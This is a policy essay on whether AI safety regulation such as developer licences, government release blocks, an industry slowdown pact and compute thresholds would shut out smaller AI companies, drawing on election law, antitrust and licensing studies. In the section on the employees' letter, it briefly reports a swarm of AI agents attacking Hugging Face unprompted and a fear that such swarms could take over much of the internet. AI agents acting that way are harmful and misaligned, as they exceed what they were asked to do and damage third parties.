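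These counts reflect the opinions of a small group of informed outsiders, given before any of the AI laws described above had taken effect. The argument about commercial success is weaker now, since by mid-2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that most of them mentioned. Without agreement on what the public interest is, it is hard to say when a policy harms it. Election lawyers have a similar problem, since they have no agreed measure of how much competition is enough.

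Two later studies used documents. The first, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the written comments that US agencies invite when they consider a rule or gather information. In theory, a company could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry can produce. The study analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal proceedings on AI and found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. Companies therefore seem unlikely to capture regulators through public comments alone, but the study could not observe private meetings, and a comment can be influential without citing anything.

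*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of companies or governments using methods that can lead to capture. The most common were shaping public debate and avoiding or disputing existing law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The paper does not claim to measure how much capture occurs, and it could not do so from articles that journalists chose to write. Like the interviews, its findings suggest that the industry usually wants less regulation.

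### Money for and against safety rules

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited by Wei and colleagues. In the same year, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with the AI industry. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

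Election money also mostly supports lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues report that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums. The PAC pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave a group supporting safety rules less than a sixth of what an opposing fund planned to spend.

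The people who run the leading AI companies are paying for opposite sides of the debate over regulation, which makes a deliberate lockup by all of them less likely. In Minnesota, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans both benefited from the ban on fusion, so neither had much reason to repeal it. The AI companies' leaders may still agree on a mild law that requires what they already do, and such a law could exclude a challenger even if nobody planned it.

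### Is the market already closed?

If the cost of training has already shut out challengers, a safety rule can do little further damage to competition. The interviewee who mentioned billion-dollar training runs made this argument, and Dario Amodei has made a related one. In a post on X that was online by August 2026, Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, and pointed to the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. He also wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Anthropic has an interest in being believed, but anyone can test the claim by checking which companies a proposal covers and what it would cost them.

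The market does not look closed. R Street reports that the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023.

Challengers can also build on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. According to Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical gap at 6 to 18 months, and calls it remarkable that laboratories with far smaller budgets have kept up so steadily.

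The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind when the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind when they are secret. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. A company that keeps its best model to itself will also look closer to its followers than it is.

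Following the leaders is therefore possible, though it can still be expensive. The argument from training costs holds for companies at the frontier, where a $5 million evaluation would add half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. The same evaluation would add 25 per cent to the costs of a challenger that could build a competitive model for $20 million. A safety rule could still exclude the challenger, which is also the company most likely to bring prices down.

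### Five questions to ask about a rule

Five questions drawn from election law theory form a new test for AI safety rules. No court or regulator applies it. A rule looks like a lockup if incumbents shaped it, it burdens challengers more than incumbents, and either the safety aim does not explain the extra burden or a less exclusionary rule would protect people equally well. If the rule is also hard to reopen, any mistake in it will last longer. The test covers only exclusion, so a law too weak to protect anybody could pass it.

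1. **Who shaped the rule?** Issacharoff wanted judges to reject any district map drawn by elected officials, whatever it looked like. That standard would condemn nearly every AI law, because companies have taken part in most of them, and Wei and colleagues consider some participation both inevitable and desirable. Company influence is better treated as a reason to look harder, as courts do when managers defend their own jobs against a takeover.

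2. **Do its costs fall harder on challengers?** A low cap on campaign donations applies to every candidate and still favours the one whom voters already know. A safety rule can likewise apply to every developer and favour the largest. The useful comparison is between the cost of the rule and the resources of each company that must pay it, and nobody needs to know the ideal number of AI companies to make it.

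3. **Does the exclusion serve the safety aim?** A law may have a good purpose and still contain a burden that the purpose does not explain, such as the lower weight limit for trucks that served two railway stations. The question therefore has to be about the particular burden. If a rule stops a challenger from releasing a dangerous model, the exclusion serves the aim.

4. **Would a less exclusionary rule do as well?** Minnesota could have dealt with borrowed votes by counting only those cast on a party's own line. An alternative AI rule has to offer the same protection, and a cheaper test that misses dangerous models does not. Somebody has to judge whether two rules are equally safe, and the people with the most information will often work for the incumbents.

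5. **Can the rule be reopened?** Congress can amend any statute, so the practical question is who will press for a change. Peltzman served on a White House committee that tried to loosen the regulation of trucks and railways in 1970 and 1971. The truckers and their union lobbied against reform, while the railways and their customers, who stood to gain from it, did not lobby for it. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had the plan dropped. Ford revived it as president in 1975, after railway failures and inflation had made the old rules too expensive to keep.

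## Would licences, release blocks or an agreed slowdown protect the leaders?

The trucking rules that Gerald Ford raised again in 1975 were a licensing system. A new trucking company had to persuade the Interstate Commerce Commission that the public needed its service, and existing truckers could argue against it at the hearing. Congress relaxed the rules in 1980. According to the economist Thomas Gale Moore, the number of licensed carriers more than doubled over the next decade, so the old rules had apparently kept out thousands of firms.

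A licence for AI developers could shut out newcomers in the same way. A power to block a model's release puts the burden on the government instead. Under an agreed slowdown, the companies hold themselves back. Whether that protects the leaders depends largely on who sets the terms and who has to follow them.

### Licences for developers

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Six days later Altman and two colleagues wrote in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website, that companies and open-source projects working below a high level of capability should need no licence. A startup could have built weaker models without a licence but would have needed one to compete with OpenAI's best. By May 2025 Altman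 had changed his position and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Dario Amodei moved in the opposite direction, towards stricter rules. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws in 2025 because it thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write stricter ones well. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this had changed, and proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Under his proposal, outside testers would check models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could block or reverse a release.

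An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Amodei's outline is milder because it lets the government block a release but does not require approval for every one. The difference shrinks if a developer has to wait for test results before it can sell anything, because a queue for testing would then delay it much as a queue for a licence would.

Waiting for a review hurts a newcomer more than an established company. Suppose a startup spends $10 million a month and has just finished its first model. A six-month review costs it $60 million before it has any customers. An incumbent that submits a new model on the same day also waits, but it keeps selling its previous one. The startup's competitive model could also be outdated by the end of the review, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

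Official discretion can have the same effect without any dishonesty. An official who licenses a dangerous model will get the blame, but nobody will blame the official for a useful model that never appeared. It is therefore safer for the official to refuse or delay an unknown applicant, while a company with a long record of approvals looks less risky. A dishonest official could also use licences to reward political allies. Amodei's proposal asks for protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and would limit the government's power to the four named dangers.

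Finally, an application requires lawyers, safety staff and documents. Like the cost of a mandatory test, this cost is fixed, so it burdens a small company more than a large one.

### What older licences did

American hospital regulation is a long-running example of requiring newcomers to get permission. New York introduced certificate-of-need review in 1964, and a federal law of 1974 pushed other states to do the same. Under these laws, a company that wants to open a hospital, add beds or buy expensive equipment must first show a state board that the community needs it. Planners feared that empty beds and idle machines would raise everyone's bills. In many states, existing hospitals can oppose the application.

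In a 2016 study for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Thomas Stratmann and Christopher Koopman found that states with these laws had about 30 per cent fewer hospitals per head than states without them. The gap was just as large in rural areas, though other differences between the states could explain some or all of it. In 1998 Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found only small savings. Long-established programmes reduced spending on acute care by about 5 per cent but did not reduce total health spending per person. They also found no surge in spending in states that abolished the requirement.

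Researchers disagree about how certificate-of-need laws affect patients. In 2002 Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues examined about 911,000 Medicare patients who had heart bypass surgery between 1994 and 1999. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the odds of dying were 22 per cent higher in states without the laws. One plausible reason is that the laws concentrated operations in fewer hospitals, whose surgeons got more practice. But Vivian Ho and colleagues reported in 2009 that states which dropped the requirement did no worse afterwards, and for a time did better, than states which kept it. Their before-and-after comparison is more informative because each state serves partly as its own control. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad studied Pennsylvania, where the law lapsed in 1996, and found that the new heart surgery programmes moved patients towards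 better surgeons. They estimated that the gains from the extra programmes roughly equalled their costs.

Hospital boards decide whether a community needs another provider, which is a question about competition. An AI licence would depend on whether a model is safe, so licences for doctors, midwives and other workers are a closer comparison. In a 2019 paper, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence for an occupation, and estimated that licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. Legislators often exempt existing practitioners from new licensing requirements. An AI law that applied only to new models would do something similar for companies that already have models on sale.

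Licensing has sometimes made people safer. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7 per cent. But in 2000 Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits and found that those who had grown up in states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more.

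Midwives' licences probably helped because many midwives had little training and an examiner could tell whether an applicant knew how to prevent infection. An AI licence would need an equally informative test, but the science is less settled. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports a government power to block models but expects officials to face contested judgement calls because no one can yet measure the risks well. When a test is less informative, the decision depends more on the official's discretion, and an applicant's reputation matters more.

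A developer licence looks like a lockup on most of the five questions. Leading companies proposed it, and its delays and fixed costs weigh most on newcomers. It improves safety only to the extent that the test can identify dangerous models. A power to block releases would exclude fewer companies and work nearly as well if officials could see a danger in time. They might not, which is the best argument for requiring permission first, at least for models whose release could not be reversed. A licence is also hard to abolish, because its holders will defend it. Congress repealed the federal law behind certificate-of-need review in the 1980s, yet about 35 states still had such laws in 2024.

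### Who can stop a dangerous model?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Anthropic draft both rely on a power to block and use the same thresholds of death, injury and damage. They differ mainly in who decides whether to block.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. The Secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip the warning if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce the evidence for the order.

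A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. A suspension could therefore last 135 days before its first renewal, and each renewal would need a fresh finding based on the facts at that time.

The Anthropic draft has a very different procedure. Hashim says any case the Commerce Department took to court would have to be separate from an outside evaluator's earlier findings.

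| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops the model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the court does | Reviews a final order afterwards, and may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question itself, without deferring to the department or the evaluators |
| While the court considers the case | The suspension normally continues | The developer may proceed until the court rules |
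| Harm to the developer and its users | Not part of the test for an order | The court must consider it |

The FRONTIER Act's procedure protects the public faster, but for up to 45 days, until the final order, a developer could bring only a constitutional challenge in court. A mistaken order would hurt a startup most, because a startup has no older models to sell in the meantime. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, so a challenger that had built its product on somebody else's suspended open-weight model might need a lawyer to find out whether the order applied to it.

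The Anthropic draft protects developers from a hasty or hostile government. In principle this includes small developers, but in practice a large company can better afford to fight a federal case. The duty to consider harm to users also favours incumbents, perhaps unintentionally. Suppose two companies release models that are equally likely to help someone build a biological weapon. One model has 200 million users, who would lose a tool they rely on, and the other has 20,000. A court that weighs harm to users has more reason to spare the first model, although the danger to everybody else is the same or greater.

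Anthropic's court fight with the Pentagon gave it reason to fear a hostile government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would have to consult the department's Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official. To guard against abuse, the bill would require the Secretary to publish final orders and notify Congress within three days of any order, and would bar a second provisional order on the same facts. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds by another route.

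These safeguards deal with wrongful suspensions, but a Secretary could also favour a company by leaving its dangerous model alone, and the emergency clause has no procedure for challenging a decision not to act. This favouritism would be just as easy under the Anthropic draft, because only the Commerce Department could ask the court for an order. Hashim adds that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, even if the department did nothing.

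Of the two clauses, the FRONTIER Act's better satisfies the five questions. An order requires a finding about a particular model, so the exclusion follows from the safety aim, and the order expires unless the government shows that the danger persists. Congress could make the clause fairer to small developers by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the suspension stayed in force. The public would lose little protection, and a startup would not have to wait out a 45-day suspension based on a Secretary's preliminary judgement.

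### From an employees' letter to a waiting period

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That is, each company feared the others would overtake it if it slowed alone.

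Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the idea of a slowdown on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building better AI, and its progress could outrun the methods for controlling it. The second was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

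Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let companies work on reducing it "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

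Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. The government did not set up the coordination that Amodei wanted. Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House on 29 September, on terms that *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

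*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block both public releases and the training or internal use of a model. It also proposes a new waiting period. After a company built a model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use that model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The purpose is to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor before people have understood it.

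Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. Its median estimate was that the wait would delay AI's takeover of all AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, but they suggest a modest delay, and Lifland wants a longer one.

### Does slowing the leaders help challengers?

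A waiting period could favour smaller companies, as Amodei says Anthropic's proposals are meant to, but only if it leaves them out.

Suppose a leader and a challenger each need six months to build a new model, and the challenger is four months behind. If the wait adds one month to each of the leader's models and nothing to the challenger's, the challenger catches up after four generations. If it adds a month to both, the challenger stays four months behind for as long as the rule lasts. The effect therefore depends on how "significantly greater capabilities" is defined. If a regulator compares each new model with the best model anywhere, only companies at the frontier have to wait. If it compares each model with the same company's previous one, a challenger that is still behind has to wait too.

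A rule that binds only models beyond the current best would also fit the safety aim, because the danger Amodei describes comes from models more capable than any that people have learned to control. A challenger that copies what the leaders did last year adds less to that danger. It could still misuse or mishandle a model that the leaders had handled carefully, but testing and blocking powers suit that problem better than a wait. A challenger that caught up would face the same wait as every other company in the same position, which would slow its attempt to take the lead.

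David Karpf, a political communication scholar, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down, and that it wanted the government to require practices it had already adopted. He adds that existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could hold the industry liable for harm without Anthropic's help. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who prefers product liability to a system of approvals, had called the November plan "regulatory capture".

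The point about timing is fair, because a slowdown that applies to everyone helps the leading company most by keeping competitors in their current order. Amodei has also written that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for the industry works better when Anthropic leads. The company therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to want to stay ahead, and outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

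Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. In November, before any law required it to, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment and delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that wanted only to hold its rivals back would have less reason to slow down first. But the sacrifice was small. Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because research continued in the meantime. A 14-day wait would have more effect, delaying fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout.

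The November essay also answers part of Sacks's complaint. Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states may exceed, which is a clear change from the October draft. He also wrote that a company that complies with safety rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but adds that liability alone is not enough because the companies' incentives do not match the public's. A company could not pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter it enough.

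### Would an agreed slowdown be a cartel?

The September exchange of promises led to a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in a federal court in California. They relied on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei publicly proposed the agreement and that his rivals publicly accepted it. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

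The plaintiffs do not dispute that the safety fears are real, and they accept that any company may decide by itself to slow down, but they object to rivals deciding together. Competition makes the products improve quickly, and an agreement to improve them more slowly takes away some of what subscribers pay for. Economists would call this a cartel that limits quality instead of raising prices. It is similar to two political parties giving each other safe seats.

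Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and that the government could issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

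A sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a code of ethics that banned competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a group of competitors cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement among AI companies to slow down because racing is dangerous looks very similar. The companies might answer that they had only made matching statements and had never agreed on anything binding.

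In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment they were supposed to be developing. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. If AI companies can meet privately to decide what is too dangerous to build quickly, outsiders will have trouble checking whether they slowed work because it was dangerous or because it was expensive.

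Few antitrust specialists want Congress to grant an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of them opposed one. Many favoured guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a statute. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as cover for standards that limited competition, and another wanted binding regulation instead of cooperation between companies. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

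If only the four leaders agreed to slow down, they would act like a cartel. Their customers would lose, but challengers would gain, just as oil producers outside OPEC sell more when OPEC cuts production. As the leaders lost ground, they would have a reason to ask that everyone slow down. They would also have a safety argument, because a careless challenger could soon reach the capabilities that the leaders were approaching with caution. If a law or an industry standard then extended the leaders' terms to everyone, the agreement could lock out challengers as well as harm customers.

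The scope of any antitrust relief therefore matters. Letting the leaders share incident reports, test results and security warnings would give them little power over anyone else, and challengers could receive the same information, but letting them agree on training schedules or release dates would allow them to manage competition directly. If a coordinated slowdown is necessary, a public authority should set it after hearing from challengers and customers. Companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey such a rule, because they would not be making an agreement with each other.

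## Do compute thresholds spare challengers or trap them?

Any AI safety rule, including a slowdown, has to specify which developers must obey it. Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold, which can make it harder for leaders to entrench themselves because it puts duties on them and exempts everyone else. If lawmakers had exempted the smaller developer from the $10 million annual test in the earlier example, only the leader would have paid, and the rule would have reduced its advantage.

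Smaller companies may not stay exempt under a fixed compute threshold. Computing gets cheaper, so they can afford the same number of operations a little more easily each year. A challenger that wants to match the leaders will also have to cross the threshold eventually, and its costs may jump when it does.

### Where the lines are

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
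| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
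| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |

Anthropic's October draft reportedly used 10²⁵ as well, and because it was based on the June framework, it probably had a similar financial test.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds are three-year totals. They average about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in AI spending for a large developer, and about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion for a very large one. The annual revenue threshold for large developers is only a thirtieth of California's, so startups stay out of that category mainly because of the spending threshold.

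A developer must meet both financial conditions to enter a tier of the FRONTIER Act, while the framework that Anthropic (2026) published requires only one. Anthropic's framework would therefore cover a laboratory that has raised $3 billion, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and sells nothing, but the FRONTIER Act would leave it out of both tiers, even if its models were the best in the world. This makes the House bill easier on a rich challenger with no sales, although such a company could be as dangerous as an incumbent.

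Compute thresholds could also catch developers who build on other companies' models. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives counts operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Suppose a startup spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model whose developer used 2×10²⁶ operations. Because the adapted model's total exceeds the threshold of 10²⁶, a lawyer could read the bill as making the startup a frontier developer. The financial tests would still exempt it from the published safety framework and the annual audit, but not from emergency orders, which can reach any developer above the compute threshold.

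Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Congress could adopt a similar rule with little loss of safety, since the original developer would keep its own duties.

### What cheaper computing does to a fixed line

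Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, performs roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second when running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. The newer B200 performs about 9×10¹⁴ operations per second at the same percentage of its maximum. If it rents for twice as much, $4 an hour, the cost falls only to $123 million.

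The change over several years is much larger. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a dollar buys 3.7 times as much after five years.

| Chip and hourly rent | Cost of 10²⁵ operations | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $2 | $14 million | $139 million |
| 9×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $4 | $12 million | $123 million |
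| The second row after five years of 30 per cent annual improvement | $3 million | $33 million |

The table covers only the rent for the final training run and leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed experiments. Some developers already pay less by training partly with lower-precision numbers, which chips process about twice as fast.

Suppose that five years from now a startup earns $20 million a year and spends $80 million a year on AI, including one training run of slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. Complying with a safety law would cost it $3 million a year. If the law had no financial test, the startup would have to spend the equivalent of 15 per cent of its revenue on compliance. An incumbent with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.015 per cent on the same work.

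The startup would avoid the heavier duties under each of the American financial tests. Its revenue is far below the $500 million threshold in California and New York. Under the FRONTIER Act, its three-year revenue of $60 million exceeds the revenue threshold for large developers, but its AI spending of $240 million does not exceed the spending threshold.

Dollar thresholds go out of date more slowly than operation counts. Five years of 3 per cent inflation would reduce the real value of a $500 million threshold by about 14 per cent, while the cost of reaching 10²⁶ operations would fall by 73 per cent. Anthropic's framework also adjusts its revenue figure for inflation.

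The EU AI Act gives a small developer much less protection. In five years a startup might cross 10²⁵ operations with a training run costing $3 million, and the law would presume that its model posed a systemic risk. The startup could try to rebut that presumption, but it would need lawyers and evidence. The Commission can also change the threshold, but small European developers depend on the Commission doing so in time.

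Forecasts suggest that a fixed threshold will soon cover many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. But one company can release many models. Epoch AI had found more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, from about a dozen developers.

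Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the leaders. They expected a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far to capture 14 to 16 new models a year, with little growth in that number. Such a rule would keep followers exempt as computing got cheaper. But developers often keep their training compute secret, so a challenger might not know where the threshold was. The rule could also stop covering a model that can help make a biological weapon once another company trained a much larger one, even though the first model would be just as dangerous.

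### Would 10²⁵ sweep in Silicon Valley?

David Sacks's main objection to the Anthropic draft is that its compute threshold falls behind as training runs grow. He put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes. At the updated prices above, a training run of that size costs about $1.2 billion, compared with $12 million for one at the proposed threshold of 10²⁵, so the threshold defines the frontier poorly.

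The financial test addresses much of this concern, because either of its two conditions, which Amodei had already proposed in June, would exempt an ordinary startup. An analysis by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), estimated that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently met Anthropic's conditions.

If the October draft kept those conditions, the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ affects only companies that are already large. It would affect, for example, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that trains its own model with 3×10²⁵ operations. Such a company is behind the frontier but could become a serious rival to Anthropic. The number of such companies will grow as more software includes AI, and a company that adds AI to an existing product will have to work out how much of its revenue counts. Sacks was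 right that the threshold would reach beyond the frontier, but "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration unless the draft dropped the financial test.

There is a safety argument for Anthropic's lower threshold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that the law might not cover some powerful models. A higher threshold exempts more challengers, but it also leaves more of their models unexamined.

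### Staying just below the line

Huxiu also predicted that a latecomer crossing Anthropic's thresholds would have to build a safety team, hire outside evaluators and set up a reporting system. A company that had to pay for all of this at once might prefer to stay small, as studies show some companies in other industries do.

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. For example, it must set up a works council and share profits with its staff. In a 2016 study of French companies between 1995 and 2007, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found unusually many companies with 49 employees and unusually few with slightly more. They estimated that the rules cost companies with 50 or more employees the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

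Small companies benefited the most, because the rules burdened their larger competitors and held down wages. Workers lost the most. A size threshold can therefore help small companies, as its supporters intend, and still discourage the most promising of them from growing.

Some of the French companies may have stayed small only on paper. Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier compared several sets of French records in 2010 and found a much smaller cluster of companies below 50 employees in payroll data than in tax data. An AI developer would find it easier to report compute below a threshold, because people can disagree about which operations belong to a training run.

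American banks responded to size thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. New York Community Bancorp, with about $49 billion, sold loans to stay below the threshold. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson reported in 2018 that banks just below the act's $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds had grown more slowly than comparable banks after it passed.

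AI developers have a stronger reason to cross a threshold. A French bakery with 49 employees can stay profitable for decades without hiring a fiftieth, but an AI company that caps its training runs at 9.9×10²⁵ operations may lose customers to better models. A company approaching $500 million in revenue is also unlikely to turn away sales to avoid publishing a safety framework. Companies are more likely to stay small deliberately where the extra duties are expensive, as they might be for a company about to become a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act.

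Lawmakers can make the increase in duties at a threshold more gradual. Since 2020, a French company has generally had to stay above the 50-employee threshold for five years in a row before the duties apply. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month totals keep one unusual year from deciding a company's status, and its two tiers add duties in two stages. But a company that becomes large after the first year would have only 90 days to publish and implement a framework and hire an auditor, while companies that are already large when the bill becomes law would have a full year. Giving later arrivals the same year would remove an advantage for incumbents that the safety aim does not explain.

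### A threshold that can only rise

In 2018, Congress raised the main asset threshold for stricter bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, though the Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked senators for a higher threshold in 2015, when his bank had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the $50 billion limit. The bank grew to more than $200 billion and collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve found in its own review that the bank would have faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements under the earlier rules, but it also blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors.

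Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security could make similar changes without going back to Congress, but could only raise the compute threshold or any of the financial amounts, not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

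The restriction protects challengers. A leading company that had captured the Under Secretary could not use the review to extend its own duties to smaller rivals. It would have to ask Congress, where those rivals and their supporters could object in public.

Companies just above a threshold would probably be the ones pushing to raise it, since they have the most to gain. If one very large developer had spent $12 billion on AI in three years and another had spent $60 billion, raising the threshold from $10 billion to $15 billion would move the first into the lighter tier and do nothing for the second. Modest increases therefore tend to help the weaker incumbents, but a series of them could eventually exempt the leaders as well. The bill has no explicit procedure for reversing an increase that turns out to be a mistake.

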